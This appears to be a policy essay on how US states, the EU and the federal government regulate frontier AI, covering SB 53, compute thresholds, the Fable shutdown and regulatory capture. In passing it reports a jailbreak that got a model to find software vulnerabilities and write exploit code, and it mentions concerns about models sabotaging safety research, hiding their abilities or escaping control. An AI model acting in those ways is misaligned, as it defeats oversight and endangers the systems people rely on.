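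A six-week delay that postpones superintelligence by only two or three days gives the world little extra time. But Anthropic's stated aim was to secure and align one model, which the delay could still achieve. The forecast is therefore evidence against relying on one company's delays to slow the field, but it does not show that Anthropic's delay was insincere.

Amodei presents these steps as the start of voluntarily following the rules he wants Congress to pass, and he hopes to formalise the steps over time. He does not offer them as a replacement for law, writing in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

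### How states turn company policies into legal duties

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (MultiState, 2025) to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not mislead the public about whether they comply. The law similarly punishes companies that lie in a prospectus, which is partly why investors can rely on one.

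SB 53 lets companies decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks and holds them to the plans they choose, rather than listing required safeguards. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

Companies can also separate their legal duties from their other promises. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees this as a sign that a company can file one document for the law and use another in practice. The state may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in a company's best-known safety policy. Having two documents isn't necessarily deceptive, since a company may want to aim higher than the law requires.

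SB 53 makes it somewhat easier to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. It protects employees who assess or manage AI risks from retaliation when they report serious dangers or breaches of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update whistleblowers monthly on the status of their reports. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that once an employee alleges retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Staff can see things that researchers can't learn from published documents, such as whether the company ran a promised test. The public will see less, because the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents companies report.

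The fines are small for companies of this size. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. A developer earning $1 billion a month from a model would make that in about 44 minutes. The law is more likely to influence companies through bad publicity or fear that an employee will report them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. GovAI notes that both laws build on frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act in Congress as essentially a federal version of the two state laws. The voluntary frameworks therefore gave legislators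 a basis for law, an effect that the frameworks' scores do not measure.

### The first dispute over SB 53

In February 2026, little more than a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help people cause significant harm through hacking. The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

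The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and the law by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had complied because it believed the model lacked that ability.

OpenAI's defence had two weak points. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have settled the meaning before the release. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

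Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The accusation therefore does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. Before 2026, an argument over one phrase in the framework would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation, but now it could also lead to fines.

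The vagueness that Schaffelder and colleagues found in company frameworks has therefore become a legal problem too. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan and be honest about following it. To avoid a similar accusation, a company could write its next framework more clearly, but it could also promise less.

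## Whether governments know enough to write good rules

SB 53 leaves the contents of a safety plan to the company, but legislators still had to say which models the law covers. They chose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and New York and Illinois use the same figure. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses a systemic risk. These thresholds are a good test of the worry about badly judged rules, because legislators wrote them into law themselves.

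### Why lawmakers count computing power

Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. It is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the European line and below the American one.

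When governments first wanted to identify the riskiest models, nobody had a reliable test for danger, but larger training runs had consistently produced more capable models. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could see which companies were gathering the resources for large training runs, roughly predict what their next models could do, and keep the burden on a few large developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats training compute as a stand-in for capability.

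The 10²⁶ figure, which the Biden administration introduced in 2023 before any model had reached it, had little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had shown models above that line to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

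Efficiency gains make any fixed computing threshold less accurate. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A dangerous model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, and the American laws would not cover it. Meanwhile, ordinary models keep growing, so the threshold can also catch harmless ones. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

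A count of training operations can also understate the ability of a model that uses more computing power after the main stage of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although it beat many frontier models at coding. The count is also the same whether a model thinks for a second or an hour.

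Lawyers would also have to decide what counts as training, such as when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or when a company uses a lot of computing power to generate artificial training data. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that wording in March 2026 to match California's.

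These are serious faults, but the harm they do depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Wrongly including a harmless model does little harm if its developer has to publish a safety plan, but much more if the developer has to wait months for a licence. The EU has also made its threshold easier to correct. A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk or change the threshold without a new law. California requires only a yearly reassessment of its threshold.

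### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would make a company's size the main trigger for regulation. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such companies change much more slowly than their models, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a spending figure.

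Rules that cover the whole company can also address dangers that no single model creates. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone but dangerous when used together.

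Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. They suggest that developers report on new abilities and precautions at regular intervals and before major decisions. The law would then not need to define when an updated model counts as new.

Maldonado wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead. That would target the risk more directly. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Compulsory outside testing would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to decide which models to test.

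A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this tactic by treating businesses under common control as one, and it would be easy to notice among so few developers. The spread of dangerous abilities to smaller companies is a harder problem. If a developer spending $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both combine a computing threshold with financial ones.

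### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, is often the main example of lawmakers going too far. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent them. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't take reasonable care if harm followed. According to CSIS, the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, and one of its most controversial parts required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

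The technical objections to the threshold were sound. Critics pointed out that computing power gets cheaper, so 10²⁶ operations would eventually cover ordinary models. Legislators responded by adding the $100 million minimum training cost, which excluded cheap models but would also have excluded a dangerous model that was cheap to train. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in the same month as the veto, showed that a model could be highly capable without an enormous training run.

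It was less fair to accuse legislators of trying to do engineers' work. The bill left developers to write their own testing plans, and courts apply the "reasonable care" standard in many industries. Companies had grounds to object that nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a frontier model. But a more precise rule would have required legislators to make more of the technical choices themselves.

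Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong industry opposition. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then commissioned a report from experts, and a year later signed SB 53.

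SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so it did not fix the fault Newsom had identified. Legislators instead dropped the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care. They added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The new law requires less of companies, so a mistake in the threshold does less harm, but the changes followed the industry's objections more closely than the technical ones.

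### Rules for particular uses

Newsom's second objection suggests regulating how people use AI, which can produce worse rules than a crude threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies other than small businesses to assess the risks of any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm would affect who saw the advertisement.

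The EU's AI Act also has rules for particular uses. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. In July an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

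Supporters of the EU's delay can call it a prudent correction. The technical standards for compliance were not ready, so enforcing the duties would have left companies unsure how to meet them. The EU changed the dates before the duties applied and kept the rest of the law, including the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU should not have set the dates before it knew whether anyone could write the standards in time, as critics of early regulation can fairly point out. Some companies had already spent money preparing for 2026, and people treated unfairly by these systems must wait longer for protection. But the delay does not show that the duties are wrong, and politicians' ignorance was not its only cause. The EU had left the detailed standards largely to industry experts, and the work was still slow.

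### The June order on voluntary review

The US government tried a different approach in June 2026, asking companies for early access to their models without writing a binding rule. President Trump had planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony after a few last-minute calls, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that industry leaders thought this would slow American companies relative to China, and the final version cut the period to 30 days.

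Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which results made a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They would work with officials to select those partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

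This avoids one weakness of thresholds based on computing power, because officials would measure a dangerous ability directly. But it covers only cyber capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. By August agencies had drafted the review process, which officials discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were.

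Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that does not justify hiding who must decide, how long they have or how a company can challenge the result.

### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took the much more forceful step of ordering Anthropic, through the Commerce Department, to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

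The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique could enable a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities.

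Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and considered the requests normal for people defending their systems.

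The government may have had stronger evidence that it kept secret. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was inclined to believe officials who said the models were dangerous, but in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* he objected that the government had published no threshold, technical finding or way to appeal. Mozilla also had a practical reason to want access, because Firefox's developers had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in a single release. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it took useful tools away from defenders.

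The order was also badly suited to an online service. The R Street Institute notes that foreign users can hide their location, and that nothing in the order stopped Americans from forwarding the model's answers abroad. The order applied only to Anthropic, although the same technique reportedly worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some critics suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* argues that the Commerce Department could have ended such speculation by explaining the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it.

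Legal scholars doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Fable's users receive answers over the internet and never see the model's weights or code, so it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything to them. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible but wanted Congress to write proper standards and procedures. He has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*.

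The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how hard they are to discover. Officials could have used such a scale to explain their decision, and companies' expertise is useful for writing this kind of rule.

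### GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and sent the government names for approval. The concern was again hacking, the area in which the most powerful version, Sol, had improved most. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Sol found the beginnings of an attack in OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, but did not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore judged the model to be below the "critical" level in its own safety framework. The government published no standard of its own to compare with that judgment.

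CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI's technical staff were in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch publicly two days later. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company permission to launch, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted."

Dean Ball, by then a critic of the administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. His criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic, which had no choice, than to OpenAI, which described its participation as voluntary. Still, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The delay lasted only about two weeks and gave CAISI time for more tests. The same review could have been a reasonable rule if it had come with a published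 threshold and a deadline.

### Building expertise inside government

CAISI's work that summer shows that government scientists can examine a frontier model. Anthropic says they tested the old and new safeguards on its Fable model and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the public learned this from Anthropic, whose product was being tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the June order took effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let it publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

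CAISI also depends on companies for access to their models. By May it had voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Those offers would improve the tests but make CAISI more dependent on a company it is supposed to check. CAISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in April it evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST, its parent agency.

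Governments struggle to recruit AI specialists because they have to compete with companies that pay very well. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, attracted by pay that universities cannot match. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would cover only 25 specialists at $400,000 each in pay and overheads, even if it spent nothing on computing power.

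Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute produced a result that was useful in the dispute over Mythos. It tested models on a simulated multi-step cyberattack, and Krikorian cites its finding that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better, and Mythos Preview came before the model the US government restricted. But the result was independent evidence that Anthropic's models were not the only ones with this ability. The British institute had given Americans more public information on that point than their own government had.

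### Regulating medicine without being a doctor

Legislators do not need to understand a technology in detail to regulate it. Few of them are doctors, but they have passed workable laws on medicine. They decide that a drug must be safe and effective, companies run the trials, and specialists at the Food and Drug Administration judge the results. Legislators could similarly decide which AI risks to control and leave the tests to people who understand them, but this would depend heavily on having an agency with enough specialists.

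The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks the government needs less expertise than many AI researchers assume. She explains in *ML people* that under product law, an industry's own experts work out how to build safe products, and their journals and conferences record what counts as good practice. Government staff only need to judge whether a company's records prove that it followed standard practice or, for a leading company, best practice. A company that did not can face fines or have to pay for the damage.

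A regulator could require companies to follow the best existing safety practice without inventing any tests. This could make frontier AI considerably safer, since Schaffelder and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks were well below that standard. But under this approach the regulator could not require a precaution that no company had yet adopted, and for some dangers, such as loss of control, nobody knows which precautions would be enough.

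Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Energy Department, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that compulsory safety tests before release, like those for drugs, are unlikely to work for AI because it has so many risks and uses and changes so quickly. A drug has a known composition and a defined purpose, whereas an AI model that passes a test of whether it helps with biological weapons might still help with fraud, or become more dangerous when someone connects it to new software.

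Release tests are worth having for the few risks where a mistake would be catastrophic, because a failed test can reveal a danger in time to fix it. But Koonin is right that passing a set of tests cannot prove a model safe, and tests become harmful if officials treat a pass as proof. They also become harmful if a long list of minor tests delays useful products.

Koonin would instead require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. Like a bank examiner, that body would stay in regular contact with the companies and could require them to fix problems early. This resembles Bryson's approach, although Koonin worries that record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater". Inspectors would need enough expertise to notice when a developer had not run an important test, because the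 records would contain no result to question.

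## Whether safety rules end up serving the largest companies

Inspectors with enough expertise could still end up serving the interests of the companies they inspect. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Stigler started from the idea that any industry would like to use the state's power to compel people. An industry might ask for subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products or barriers to new competitors. He expected established firms usually to prefer barriers over subsidies, because new competitors would claim a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000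 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Voters seldom block such measures, because they elect representatives instead of voting on each one.

ProMarket calls the phrase "as a rule" the most obvious weakness of the theory, because Stigler had not shown that most regulation works this way. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's defence of a milder version. A rule can make people safer and still favour big firms. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials needed to prove that a medicine works than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

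Stigler also found that politics can favour small firms. When the government shared out rights to import oil, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. AI laws that exempt small developers follow a similar pattern.

### Rules that are too weak and rules that are too heavy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, the captured rules can be too weak to restrain companies or too burdensome for the largest companies' smaller rivals.

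Critics of self-regulation mostly fear weak rules, because companies that write their own standards can choose ones they already meet. Critics of government regulation often worry instead that rules will be too burdensome. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator could fall under the influence of lawyers, teachers and other professions whose work AI threatens. A law that demanded hundreds of pages of reports but never stopped a dangerous model would both burden small developers and fail to protect anyone.

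Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those played down the concern. One said legal barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the American frontier AI laws had passed.

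### What compliance costs a start-up

People who fear that heavy rules favor large companies point to fixed costs. An audit or a safety report costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget.

Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $65 billion in August 2026, can stand in for a frontier developer's budget. The exemption in the last column applies to companies with revenue below $500 million, the same cutoff used for the main duties in California's SB 53.

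| Company | Yearly budget | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Company just above the exemption | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the same rule would ruin the start-up but barely affect the frontier developer. An exemption would limit the cost to 2% of revenue for any covered company. The critics are therefore right about uniform rules, but most current American laws and bills on frontier AI are not uniform. A start-up with $20 million also could not train a model large enough for these laws to cover.

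Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that the exemptions free them in practice. He gives no figures, but costs could plausibly reach an exempt company. A bank might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, or investors might want a young company to prepare for outgrowing the exemption. If that cost the start-up $500,000 a year, it would be 2.5% of its budget, a larger share than any company the law covers would spend. Frazier reasonably suggests judging these laws by what small companies experience as well as by what the text exempts.

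Many small companies build products on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cannot afford to train their own. Exempting those companies from a law does not help them if the law stops a larger developer from publishing the model they need. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the adviser Eric Miller in the Washington Examiner, predicts that businesses would then have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

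A duty to withdraw dangerous models would help companies that sell closed models, whatever the legislators intended, because a developer cannot recall published weights. But this also makes a dangerous open model harder to contain, so a stricter rule for it could be justified. The rule would look more like regulatory capture if it also covered open models that add little to what attackers can already do.

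### Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has long accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. He repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied at length on X. Kahn (2026) recounts the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. Anthropic had taken the same position when it endorsed SB 53. This is his best point, because a company seeking the kind of protection Stigler described would be unlikely to ask for rules that bind it but exempt its smaller rivals. He also said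 he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn notes that China already has stricter laws than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily.

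Approval delays are a stronger reason than compliance costs to think that safety rules favor the largest companies. A challenger might spend $1 billion a year and have nothing to sell until its first model comes out. The $10 million compliance cost would be 1% of its annual budget, but a two-month wait for approval would use up about $167 million. Anthropic could keep selling its older models while it waited. Exemptions for small companies would not help this challenger because it is already large, and Anthropic's own June proposal would cover it.

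However, that proposal did not require approval before every release, so Sacks's objection applies better to bills that do, such as the MONITOR Act. An approval queue could also help smaller rivals if it applied only to the most capable models.

According to Sacks, the deeper disagreement is that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". A regulator that decides who may release the best models concentrates power, even if it treats every company fairly. But Amodei had already argued in his post that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Leaving the industry alone would not necessarily spread economic power more widely.

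### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft federal law. The report made it possible to check what the company asks for in private.

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine each frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury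 to more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the draft did not mention the harm to the public from refusing one. States would also lose their own power to suspend a model. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the Californian senator who wrote SB 53, questioned whether the draft met the condition Anthropic itself set in June for overriding state laws, which was that the federal law be at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

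Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical of the bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, according to comments collected by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would, but it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave the government almost no power to write further rules. It also did not require auditors to be licensed, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

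Much of the anger was about the damage threshold, although Anthropic had copied it from SB 53, California's law. That law does not let officials block models, so the threshold does less harm there. In Anthropic's draft, as in the FRONTIER Act, it would prevent officials from stopping a model over an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating developers' ability to shut models down. He said it was "probably time" to reconsider the threshold, and that Anthropic was working on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended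 requiring a court order as a guard against abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

Sacks made the opposite complaint, saying the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

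The draft supports the fear of weak rules more than the fear of heavy ones. Its most criticised provisions would have protected Anthropic and its large rivals equally from the government. Self-interest is not the only explanation for them, because in June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market without publishing a standard. Bullock accepted that someone who cared about safety might limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Congress has not passed the draft, so it is not a case of capture, but it shows why legislators should not treat even the most safety-minded developer as a neutral adviser on how to regulate developers.

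### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Lobbying is only one way companies influence policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees identified agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China. They named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and the funding of academic research in 10.

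In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted such tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Companies and their allies most often justified them by saying that regulation stifles innovation. The count reflects what journalists reported, and the paper does not claim to measure how far companies have captured policy.

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI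 and Anthropic both say these groups are independent of them. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that some of the money on Anthropic's side came from donors whose names are not public.

By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on congressional races, and the groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written state AI safety rules. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million opposing him, while an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost his primary 39% to 35%.

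Spending did not reliably win seats for either side. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two committees on the industry's side spent that sum on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, and that several Republicans backed by Anthropic's allies lost too. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. But winning close races may not have been the main aim. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who already expected to win, which could earn goodwill. A critic quoted there thought the network wanted to scare legislators away from AI safety.

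The split among AI companies makes it harder for them to capture policy as a bloc. In Massachusetts, for example, Anthropic supported a state safety bill while OpenAI objected to its wording on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. But the public isn't represented in a contest between two groups of wealthy companies, which may agree on terms that suit them both.

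### Safeguards against capture

Most proposed safeguards are untested on AI, and Wei and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary. The most common proposal for an industry body is to appoint independent directors, but most of FINRA's directors are independent and critics still find it lenient.

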